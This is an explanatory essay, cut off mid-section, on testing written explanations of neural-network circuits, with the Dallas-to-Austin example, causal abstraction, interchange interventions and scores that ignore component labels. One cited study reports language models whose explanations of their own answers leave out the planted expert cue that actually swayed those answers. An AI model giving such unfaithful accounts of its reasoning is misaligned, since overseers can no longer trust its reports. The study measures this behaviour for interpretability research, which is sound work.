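# Testing written explanations of neural network circuits, and how errors in their labels add up

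## What an explanation of a circuit claims

A circuit explanation is a written account of how several parts of a neural network work together to produce one behaviour, such as answering a question about geography. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, write these explanations after experimenting on a network's insides, and language models now write some too. An explanation is hard to check because it makes several kinds of claim at once, and an experiment that supports one kind can leave the others untested.

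### How a transformer carries information

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Gemma-3-4B, the small open Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, studied, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. Every layer makes two additions to the vector. First, its attention heads bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Then its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a bank of simple units called neurons, processes each token's vector separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the result as a running sum:

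rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is a token's vector after layer i, aᵢ is what attention adds and mᵢ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. So if a prompt ends "Dallas is", anything the network computes at "Dallas" can affect the answer only if attention moves it to "is".

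A component is any part that an account mentions: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a feature. Researchers use features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They train a second, larger set of units to reproduce what the MLP layers do, with only a few units active at a time, and hope that each unit, or feature, stands for one idea. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million such features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. Features may not be necessary, since Arora and colleagues found that raw neurons give circuits about as small and as accurate.

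A label is a short description of what a component responds to or does. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote most of their labels by hand, after looking at the texts that activate a feature most and the next words it promotes. Features in early layers often respond to one word. Many in late layers push the network towards one output and get labels like "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label.

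An attribution graph puts these pieces together for a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source feature is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people merge features that play the same part into a supernode with one label. In a prompt about a made-up acronym, for instance, Ameisen and colleagues merged three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, because all that mattered there was the initial D.

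The merging throws a lot away. For the prompt about Dallas that much of this research uses, Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, started from a graph of 1,182 features in Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model. The public version that humans annotated keeps 21 of that graph's features, in five supernodes. (The graph is itself computed on an approximate stand-in for the network, which brings in errors of its own.)

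### Finding the parts and saying what they do

Circuit research has two jobs, and progress on one need not mean progress on the other. The older job is to find the components that matter. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this job in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their procedure works backwards through the network from the output. At each step, it overwrites the activation on each incoming connection in turn and keeps the connections where this changes the result. The procedure produces a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts and connections.

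The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the network prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. Arora and colleagues compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value, and ∅ is the network with every node fixed that way. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole. With about 200 neurons they came close to that on a test of subject–verb agreement. There are no words anywhere in this formula. Someone could shuffle all the labels in a circuit diagram and its faithfulness would not move.

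The other job is to say what the parts do. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, isolate this job by taking circuits that other researchers had already found and asking an AI agent only for the function of each component. In practice the two jobs overlap. When Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, their automatic method returned 257 neurons. They then picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. The explanation a reader gets depends on that choice, and the circuit's faithfulness is not evidence that the choice was right.

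### Interfering with the network

Researchers test whether a network works as its diagram suggests by changing something inside the network and watching the output, because reading the diagram's labels cannot show this.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value drawn from another input. In *ADAG*, a later paper on describing circuits automatically, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a group of Llama's neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero. The probability that Llama answers the Dallas question with "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

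Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a prompt asking for the capital of Russia, and replaced the vector at "Russia" with the vector from the same position in a prompt about Japan. When they did this at any layer up to 21, the network answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 onward it still answered "Moscow", because the later tokens already held the information needed for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying from a normal run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way shows which are necessary to keep it.

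An interchange intervention makes the same kind of copy, but the experimenter uses the explanation to predict the new output. If the vector at the city's name carries the state, as the explanation claims, then copying that vector from a prompt about Oakland into the prompt about Dallas should produce "Sacramento". Any other new answer counts against the explanation. In Gemma-3-4B, the copy changes the answer up to layer 24. Across pairs of US cities, a narrower edit that exchanged only the state produced the predicted capital for 92% of 40 pairs, and copying the full vector did so about as often. The method, which Conmy and colleagues credit to earlier work by Geiger and others, also has the advantage of using values that occur in the network, whereas zeros and averages may put the network in a condition it would never reach by itself.

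None of these experiments shows much on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes strong evidence for a circuit as a pattern of results in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit.

### The Dallas account

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". On their account, the model first retrieves Texas and then Austin. They say features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate a group labelled "say Austin", which raises the probability of that word.

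Their tests mostly matched the account's predictions. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They also report that a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route, and that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other groups have since found similar steps in other models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several laboratories, describes "Texas" followed by "say Austin" in Gemma-2-2B, again with paths that run directly from Dallas to Austin.

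The sentence "the model first recalls Texas and then Austin" is short, but it asserts at least this much (and a version exact enough to compute with needs more):

- The named groups of components matter to the answer.
- Each group represents what its label describes, so the "Texas" group is about Texas and not, say, about the American South.
- Information passes along the arrows, from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin.
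- The same thing happens on some range of other inputs. Authors often leave this range unstated, and readers tend to fill it in generously.

### How each claim can fail alone

A group can have a good label and still not matter much. Arora and colleagues found six groups in Llama, including one labelled "state". They scaled each group's activity up or down, which changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Yet in *ADAG*, a human description of a "state" group from this circuit predicted which input words drive it, with a correlation of 0.93. The scaling experiment may have missed smaller effects, since it reports only the top answer at one chosen strength per group. Still, it gives little support to an account in which "state" plays a leading part in producing "Austin", even if the rest of the account is right.

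The opposite failure, in which neurons affect the answer but don't carry the information their label describes, is probably easier to miss. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, while it answered two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrasings and new questions, so by the usual standards these neurons matter. But replacing their values with values from questions about other capitals barely changed the preference, because the neurons hold nearly the same value whatever the question is. The model depends on that constant signal, and there is no sign that the signal contains information about any particular capital, although a label about capitals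 would have seemed natural from the first results.

Arrows are harder to check, as an example from Gemma-3-4B shows. Zahedi and colleagues used a lens, a method that decodes a vector into words, and could read "Texas" in two places: at "Dallas" from layer 6, and at the final word "is" from layer 23. The vector at "is" affects the answer, because replacing it with the one from the Oakland prompt changes the answer from layer 25 on. But exchanging Texas for California at "is" makes the network answer "California", and across US cities that edit gives the new state's capital at most 8% of the time. The same exchange at the city's name works 92% of the time. So the network computes the capital from the copy of Texas at "Dallas". A diagram in which Texas moves from "Dallas" to "is" and is turned into Austin there would be wrong, even though it names parts that matter and labels both correctly.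 A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the edit itself may have been poor, but this one did change the output, to a state instead of a capital.

An attribution graph covers one prompt, which is why Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. How widely the Dallas account applies therefore has to be tested on other prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to group the features for 100 prompts of this type in Gemma-2-2B, half about US states and half about countries. The language model produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them, and suppressing that supernode lowered the probability of the right answer. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect Gemma-2-2B from each of the 50 states' capitals to each of the others and succeeded for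 72.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.7% using random features. The 72.8% figure counts the best of several edits for each pair. A few states, including Nevada and Vermont, hardly ever worked as targets, perhaps because the model seldom names their capitals even without an edit.

The two-step explanation has clearer limits in Gemma-3-4B. The model answered 25 of 46 questions about US cities correctly, and most of its errors stop halfway. For example, it answers "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Tampa. In these cases the model may complete the first step, but it fails at the second. When the city was outside the United States, the capital became readable at the final word no later than the country in 77% of cases, which looks more like a memorised link from city to capital than two steps. Yet swapping the country at the city's name still redirected the answer 98%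 of the time. Both routes may exist, with the edit overriding the memorised one, but these experiments cannot confirm or rule this out.

Researchers judge accounts of this kind by four standards. The most direct is agreement under intervention, where researchers change the network's insides and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. The second is predictability, which measures how well someone who has only the written account can forecast what the components will do. The third is agreement with a known mechanism, where researchers build or train a network to work in a way they have chosen, then check whether an account of it is correct. The fourth is agreement with experts, which compares the account with what human specialists have published about the same circuit.

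## Turning a written explanation into a testable hypothesis

An experiment can only count against an explanation that predicts the result. "The model first recalls Texas and then Austin" predicts very little, because it doesn't specify where the network represents Texas, what else the network could represent there, or what would happen to the answer if it did. Researchers have to specify these details before running any tests. The usual method is to rewrite the explanation as a high-level causal model, which is a small set of named variables with a rule for each, and to add an alignment, which states which part of the network carries which variable.

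### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. Suppose someone's explanation is that the network adds x and y, then adds z. The rewritten version has an intermediate variable S = x + y and an output S + z. The alignment is the further claim that a particular place in the network, L, carries S.

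We can test the hypothesis that L carries x + y by running the network on (1, 2, 3) but replacing the activation at L with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, L now holds 9, and the network adds the 3 from the original input and outputs 12. Any other output means that the hypothesis or the alignment is wrong.

This pair of inputs is a poor test by itself, though, because the output would also be 12 if L carried y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (2 + 10). Copying from (4, 6, 9) instead gives a different prediction for each sum, with 13 for x + y, 16 for y + z and 15 for x + z. Geiger and colleagues require the right output for every pair of inputs, which removes the problem. With three digits there are a million pairs, and a computer can run them all. When the inputs are sentences, there are too many pairs to run, so the choice of test inputs matters a good deal.

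### Causal abstraction in symbols

The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. In the first, we change something inside the network, run it, and translate the result into the terms of the explanation. In the second, we translate the change itself into those terms, make it in the high-level model, and run that model.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this exact. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others. The network is itself a causal model, L, whose variables are its activations. The explanation is a much smaller one, H. For each variable X in H, the alignment supplies two things:

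- Π_X, the set of activations that carry X;
- π_X, a function that turns the values of those activations into a value of X.

The functions π combine into a translation τ, from states of the network to states of H. They also fix a translation ω, from interventions on the network to interventions on H. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, H abstracts L under this alignment if

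τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. Here L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values that all the variables end up with. No real language model meets this condition exactly, so researchers usually report the share of interchange interventions that come out as predicted, the interchange intervention accuracy.

Any alignment consists of ignoring some activations, merging others into one variable, and merging many values into one. For the Dallas prompt, we ignore nearly the whole network, treat a group of features as one variable called "state", and count many slightly different activation patterns as "Texas". In the last step, we can choose a label that is too specific, like "crimson" in an example that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird learns to peck at anything red, so saying "crimson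 made it peck" is misleading because it suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet.

The activations in Π_X can be individual neurons or directions spread over many neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a common variant that uses such directions. It rotates the vector into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation while the network and the high-level model stay fixed.

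### The Dallas account, step by step

The first step is to cut the account into single claims. The account that Lindsey and colleagues gave of Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to roughly these:

1. The "Texas" group of features carries the state that contains the city.
2. The "say a capital" group carries what the prompt asks for.
3. The network combines the state and the request to get the answer.
4. The city affects the answer only through the state.

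The phrase "first Texas, then Austin" suggests claim 4 to most readers, but Lindsey and colleagues would not accept it, because they found a shortcut. A translator therefore has to write the claim down and then decide whether to keep it, and keeping it gives the simplest model.

With claim 4 in place, the high-level model needs five variables. The prompt supplies City and Word, the network works out State and Request, and the output is Answer. State can take 50 values. Request can take as many values as there are relations to test, and two are enough here: capital and largest city. The rules are:

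State = the state that contains City

Request = the relation that Word names

Answer = the entry for (Request, State) in a table of facts

The alignment then maps State to the "Texas" group and its counterparts for other states, and Request to the "say a capital" group and its counterparts for other relations. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any perturbation, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. They did vary how strongly they activated the new features, and some swaps needed stronger activation than others, notably when the new features did not represent a US state. Ideally, the alignment also fixes that strength in advance, because a tester who can keep increasing it has more chances to get the predicted word.

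The declared inputs determine much of the explanation's claim. The translator must exclude "Portland", since there are Portlands in both Oregon and Maine, and must also decide how to handle prompts that the network gets wrong. Gemma-3-4B got nearly half of the questions about US cities wrong.

An explanation of how a network processes one sentence also doesn't automatically apply to paraphrases of it. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) replaced single words with synonyms, searching for replacements that disturb the active features, and compared lists of the 20 most active features before and after. For one set of features in Gemma-2-2B, 57% of the features on either list were on both, averaged over layers. This fell to 33% when all the content words were replaced. In one example, the labels changed from the "pathogen" sense of "culture" to the "workplace"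 sense. Some of the change may come from the network itself rather than from the features, since GPT-2, an older and smaller model, predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

The last step is to write down what would refute each claim. For claim 1, a tester might commit to rejecting the claim if fewer than 80% of state swaps produce the new state's capital. By that standard, the edit at the city's name in Gemma-3-4B would pass and the edit at the final word would fail. Setting the threshold before the analysis prevents anyone from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one that fits, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains.

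A test must also be able to fail. When Lindsey and colleagues edit a group of features, their method holds the earlier layers at set values, so some effects the graph predicts in those layers are guaranteed to appear. They call this agreement trivial and rely mostly on the model's output.

The table gives the predicted outputs for the Dallas prompt. The right-hand column is for a rival model in which the network has memorised facts about each city and State has no effect on the answer. The donor is the prompt that supplies an activation.

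| Change to the Dallas prompt | Two-step account | Memorised facts about the city |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin | Austin |
| State, from a donor about the capital of Oakland's state | Sacramento | Austin |
| Request, from a donor about the largest city of Dallas's state | Houston | Houston |
| State and Request, from those two donors | Los Angeles | Houston |

Changing the state can separate the two models, but changing the request alone cannot. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the state, Claude answered "Sacramento", which favours the two-step account. They tested the request less exactly, by suppressing the "say a capital" group, and Claude gave an answer that was not a capital. This fits the account, but "Houston" would have been much more specific evidence for it.

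Adding the shortcut back makes the table harder to fill, because the explanation then needs a rule for what happens when one route favours Austin and the other Sacramento. Without that rule, either answer fits, so the second row can no longer refute the explanation.

### What a label can claim

Claims 1 and 2 are about what a group "carries", but a bare label like "Texas" could mean several things. It could mean that the component responds to Texas, meaning it is active on text about the state, or that it carries the state, meaning later parts of the network use it to tell Texas from California. It could also describe a downstream effect, such as making "Austin" more likely.

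Researchers can test a claim about what a component responds to by giving someone the label and some new texts, then checking whether they can predict when the component is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that automatic labels rest on this kind of evidence, which does not confirm the component's causal role. Testing a claim about the component's effects requires an intervention, in which researchers raise or lower its activity and measure the output.

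Testing a claim that a component carries the state requires swapping the component's activations between prompts that differ in the state. Training a probe, a small classifier that reads the state from the activations, is not enough because it can only show that the information is present. Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that does not affect the output. Conversely, Yavuz's neurons affect the answer but show no sign of carrying the capital.

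Joshi and colleagues arrange such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The bottom rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. They place the claim "this feature corresponds to the concept in its description" on the top rung, and argue that neither descriptions nor ordinary interventions can determine what a feature means.

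This is convincing for a label meant to hold on every input, but it seems too strict for a claim that specifies its inputs and values. If swapping a component between prompts about any two of the 50 states reliably changes the answer to the matching capital, then the component carries the state on those prompts, even if it does something else on others.

### One sentence, two hypotheses

The sentence "the Texas features lead the model to say Austin" is a natural summary of the Dallas diagram, but it can mean two things. The features could represent the state, which the network then uses to look up the capital, or they could already represent the answer, Austin. The second is possible because "capital" comes before "Dallas" in the prompt, so the network could have worked out Austin by the end of the city's name.

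The original sentence fits both readings, and the Oakland swap can't separate them because both predict "Sacramento". A donor prompt that can is "the largest city of the state containing Oakland is". If someone copies the state features from that prompt into the Dallas prompt, the first reading still predicts "Sacramento", but the second predicts "Los Angeles".

Whoever designs the experiment chooses between the two readings, perhaps without noticing. If that person also wrote the explanation, they have a reason to prefer whichever reading passes the test. It is safer for the author to commit to a reading before seeing any results. A tester who has only the sentence should test both readings and report both scores.

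In some cases, examining the network does not resolve the question either. Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe a circuit with four binary inputs that checks whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares the two results. They also give a second causal model, which stores the result for the first pair in one variable and the final answer in another. Flipping the first pair's result flips the output in the first model but not in the second, where no other variable depends on it.

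Yet each model is an exact translation of the other, just as two sets of axes can describe the same point. The claim "the circuit checks the first pair on its way to the answer" is true of only one of them. To choose between the models, researchers have to decide which translations to allow, a question the experiments cannot settle.

### Attempts to make the step exact

One remedy is to write the explanation as a program from the start. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, does this and gives the comparison to a solver, software that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. For a circuit C, a program P and a declared set of inputs D, the solver looks for

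an x in D such that d(C, x) ≠ P(x)

where d(C, x) is the circuit's choice among the allowed answers. If no such x exists, the program describes the circuit's choices on all of D. The solver also checks that each connection matters for at least one input, that irrelevant changes to the input leave the choice alone, and that small disturbances to the circuit's final vector do too.

Somani's main example is a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2. The circuit has three connections and passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. The list of prompts is finite, so running them all would also test the agreement with P. The solver is more useful for the disturbances, because there are infinitely many of them.

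Somani acknowledges that the proof concerns a rebuilt network. Somani removed the normalisation steps from a model that already used simplified attention and activation functions, replaced attention heads with programs, and then trained only the parts that read the programs' results. In earlier attempts on a tiny model, ordinary retraining had restored the behaviour by bypassing the installed program. The same approach did not produce a small circuit for matching brackets, a task that needs much the same algorithm, because the extracted circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads. The proof is therefore good evidence that exact explanations are possible in a network designed for them, but much weaker evidence about networks as they come out of training.

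In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe that an interchange test uses only the high-level model's predicted output, not its internal steps. The investigator therefore needs to declare only the possible answers and a rule for which answer should follow an exchange, rather than write a full algorithm.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the correct option. If the donor's correct option is fourth, the exchange should make the network answer "A", whatever label the donor used. For Dallas, the declaration would be a list of state capitals and the rule that the prompt's answer changes to the donor's. A rule can also include a condition. For instance, exchanging a city's continent should change the answer to a question about continents but not the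 answer to a question about languages.

The method then searches for a small part of the activations that behaves as declared. It takes the expected answers from the unedited network, so it needs no answer key and works even where the network is wrong. On a standard benchmark, it located variables about as well as a method trained on answers computed from a full algorithm. But it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs, because both become the same declaration. This would happen with the two readings of the Texas sentence unless the investigator included donors that ask for something other than a capital.

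Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, concentrates on the evidence. The question is whether a language model, when it explains an answer it has given, uses the information that caused the answer. Each test item opened with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. This raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, although in those models' explanations the expert hardly ever came up. Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the expert's choice affected the computation behind the explanation. Every effect had to exceed that of a control:

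specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Here Δ is the measured change in the output, I_C is the intervention on the variable in question, and I_0 is a matching intervention that contains no information about that variable.

The scrambled-label control changed how the most promising result was interpreted. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the expert's choice very well (R² reached 0.95), and editing along it changed the output more than editing along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so Eftekharizadeh did not count the result as evidence that the model used the direction. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, so the cause is unclear.

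Eftekharizadeh built each test on one set of items, froze the design on a second and analysed a third set only once. A failed test means only "not established", because the information could affect the explanation by a route that nobody tested. A similar control for the Dallas account, also easy to run, is to copy the state features from a prompt about Houston. The edit is of the same type, but the state is still Texas, so the answer should stay "Austin".

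### Language models as translators

Writing out variables, rules and tests by hand is slow, and language models can now do some of it. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where an attention head attends and had it write a Python program instead of a prose explanation. Given a text, the program predicts where the head will attend. The researchers checked the programs by measuring the overlap between predicted and actual attention on new text, and by putting the programs into the network in place of the heads.

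The programs often fit well, but for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2, a program written for some other head scored higher than the one written for that head. Replacing a quarter of a model's heads with programs made its text prediction worse by as little as 16% on average. In TinyLlama, deleting the same heads instead did about as little damage, up to a quarter of all heads, so the replacement test provides little evidence that those programs are right.

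HyVE, the system in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to translating prose into a test. It writes a hypothesis about a component in plain English, then a plan that states the prediction, the intervention, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis, and finally the code to run the test.

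For 17 components, two people rated from 0 to 2 whether each model's plans would test the hypotheses. The lower of the two ratings averaged 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71 for the much smaller Qwen-3-Coder. Although GPT-5.4's plans were rated highest, its code was the least reliable, running without errors only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude. These percentages don't measure whether the code tested the right thing. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but 17 components are too few to say much about the planning.

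One of the flawed plans tested only part of its hypothesis, which was that a component detects spam by combining features from earlier words. The plan was to alter the component at the spam words, switch off one neuron and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the component matters for detecting spam, but not that it combines features from earlier words, which was the more interesting part of the claim.

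Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. The agent ran an intervention in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it inferred an explanation from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

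## Agreement between explanation and network under intervention

Shuffling the labels on a finished circuit diagram is a quick way to test a score meant to measure what an explanation claims about its components. For example, the group of features that responds to "capital" might get the label "Texas", and the "Texas" group the label "say Austin". The explanation is then nonsense, so the score should drop sharply.

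### Scores that ignore the labels

Circuit faithfulness fails this test, as do completeness and minimality, two scores that often accompany it. Completeness measures whether the circuit includes everything the network uses for a task, and minimality measures whether it includes anything unnecessary. To compute either score, an experimenter removes connections and runs what is left, which requires only a list of parts.

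*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar ideas into three statistical tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the whole network to be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The independence test requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining parts is statistically independent of the original network's performance. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and checks that a genuine connection makes more difference when removed than most of the added paths do.

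They tried the tests on six published circuits. Two came from networks compiled from programs, and these passed everything. The other four came from trained transformers and did worse:

- The circuit for induction, which continues repeated text (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"), passed independence and minimality.
- A circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation passed only minimality.
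- A circuit that picks a later year than the one in the prompt passed none of the tests, and about half its connections could go without much loss of faithfulness.
- The circuit for indirect object identification also passed none. Its task is to finish a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary".

These results provide substantial evidence about which connections belong in a circuit. But the published account of the last circuit also gives its attention heads roles, such as "name mover", and the results don't test those. Swapping all the roles among the heads would not have changed the results.

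It is easy to make the same mistake when scoring actual sentences. Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, generated short explanations of how GPT-2 Small completes the Mary and John sentences, and scored them with two formulas:

sufficiency = (sum of the contributions of the cited heads) / LD(clean)

comprehensiveness = 1 − LD(ablated) / LD(clean)

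LD is the logit difference, which measures how strongly the network prefers "Mary" to "John". "Clean" means the unmodified network, and "ablated" means the network without the cited heads. The scores depend only on which heads an explanation cites, so two explanations that cite the same heads get the same scores, even if one is wrong about what every head does.

The scores are also rather weak measures of the list of heads. Six heads from the known circuit had a sufficiency of 100% on all 50 prompts, but they accounted for only 61.4% of the preference on a separate patching measure, so the 100% is hard to take literally. Their comprehensiveness was 22%, which Mahale attributes to backup heads that take over when others are missing. Six random heads had a higher comprehensiveness, 28.8%, and their combined score was 35.6%, compared with 36.0% for the circuit heads.

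Mahale also rated the quality of the writing. An explanation earned points for naming specific heads, giving attention percentages, and mentioning the prediction, the indirect object and the subject. Explanations from a language model averaged 99%, while those from a fixed template got 60% because they contained no actual percentages and never named the subject. The score depends on whether these items appear in the text, so the sentence "GPT-2 predicts 'Mary' because L9H9, which detects the ends of sentences, gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John 7.0%" would earn full marks even though the role it gives L9H9 is false.

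### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange interventions do test the labels, because the tester needs the label to predict the output. The usual score is the share of correct predictions. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, define it for one variable of the high-level model as

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b ← s) = H(b ← s)]

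where the sum runs over all pairs (b, s) in a test set D. Here b is the base input and s is the donor. N(b ← s) is the network's output on b after the tester copies in the activations for that variable from s, and H(b ← s) is the high-level model's output after the same exchange. The bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't. A score of 1 on every possible intervention would amount to the exact agreement that Geiger and colleagues require for causal abstraction.

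The table below gives an invented example. Every prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains a city, and the tester copies the activations at one location from the donor prompt into the base prompt. One explanation labels this location "the state". A second explanation, with shuffled labels, labels it "what the prompt asks for". Since every donor prompt also asks for a capital, the second explanation predicts that copying the activations will never change the answer.

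| Base city | Donor city | Prediction from "the state" | Prediction from "what the prompt asks for" | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Oakland | Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento |
| Oakland | Dallas | Austin | Sacramento | Austin |
| Dallas | Miami | Tallahassee | Austin | Florida |
| Miami | Dallas | Austin | Tallahassee | Austin |
| Dallas | Houston | Austin | Austin | Austin |
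| Oakland | Miami | Tallahassee | Sacramento | Sacramento |

The first account is right in four of six rows, so its IIA is 0.67. The second is right in two, so its IIA is 0.33. Shuffling the labels halves the score, although the components and the experiment are the same.

The Houston row, the same-state control from the previous section, passes under both labels. Without it, the scores are 0.60 and 0.20. A test set full of such rows would give almost any label a high score, so a reader needs to know how often the account predicted a change as well as the overall score.

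Definitions also differ for accounts with several variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* counts a pair as a success only if the exchange works for every variable in the account. This gives an account with many variables more ways to fail than scoring each variable separately does, so scores from the two definitions aren't comparable.

### Causal scrubbing

A typical interchange test exchanges one variable and checks for a predicted change. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes all the exchanges that, according to the explanation, should not affect the network's performance, and it makes them at the same time. This gives a single number for the whole explanation.

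The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the explanation, and a correspondence that matches parts of the network to steps of the explanation. Unlike the alignments in the previous section, the correspondence doesn't specify which activations stand for which values.

In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of the two is. The explanation also says that part C and the third number don't matter. The tester may therefore replace A's activation with its activation on any other input that gives the same result for A's check, and C's activation with its activation on any input.

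The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes such swaps at every step. With inputs chosen for illustration, one run goes like this:

1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7). According to the explanation, D is true for it.
2. Draw another input for which D is true, such as (1, 9, 2). D no longer has to match the reference in any other way.
3. Move back to the parts that feed D. For A, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) that the first number is not greater than 3, such as (2, 8, 8). For B, draw one that agrees that the second number is greater than 3, such as (0, 7, 5). For C, draw anything.
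4. Move back again. Only the first number should matter to A, so give A the 2 and take the other numbers from a random input. Give B the 7 in the same way.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and compare its output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the explanation is right, A finds a number that is too small, B finds one that is large enough, and D is still true. If someone swaps the labels of A and B, the first number that reaches A and the second number that reaches B are random, and D's value has little to do with the reference. Performance falls, so this score passes the shuffling test.

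The method still doesn't test a label's full meaning. Changing A's label to "the first number is 3 or less" and adjusting D's rule to match doesn't change the score, because the new label sorts inputs into the same two groups. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method checks only these groupings and so cannot rule out every wrong explanation.

The score is the share of performance that survives the scrubbing:

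share recovered = (L(random) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(random) − L(network))

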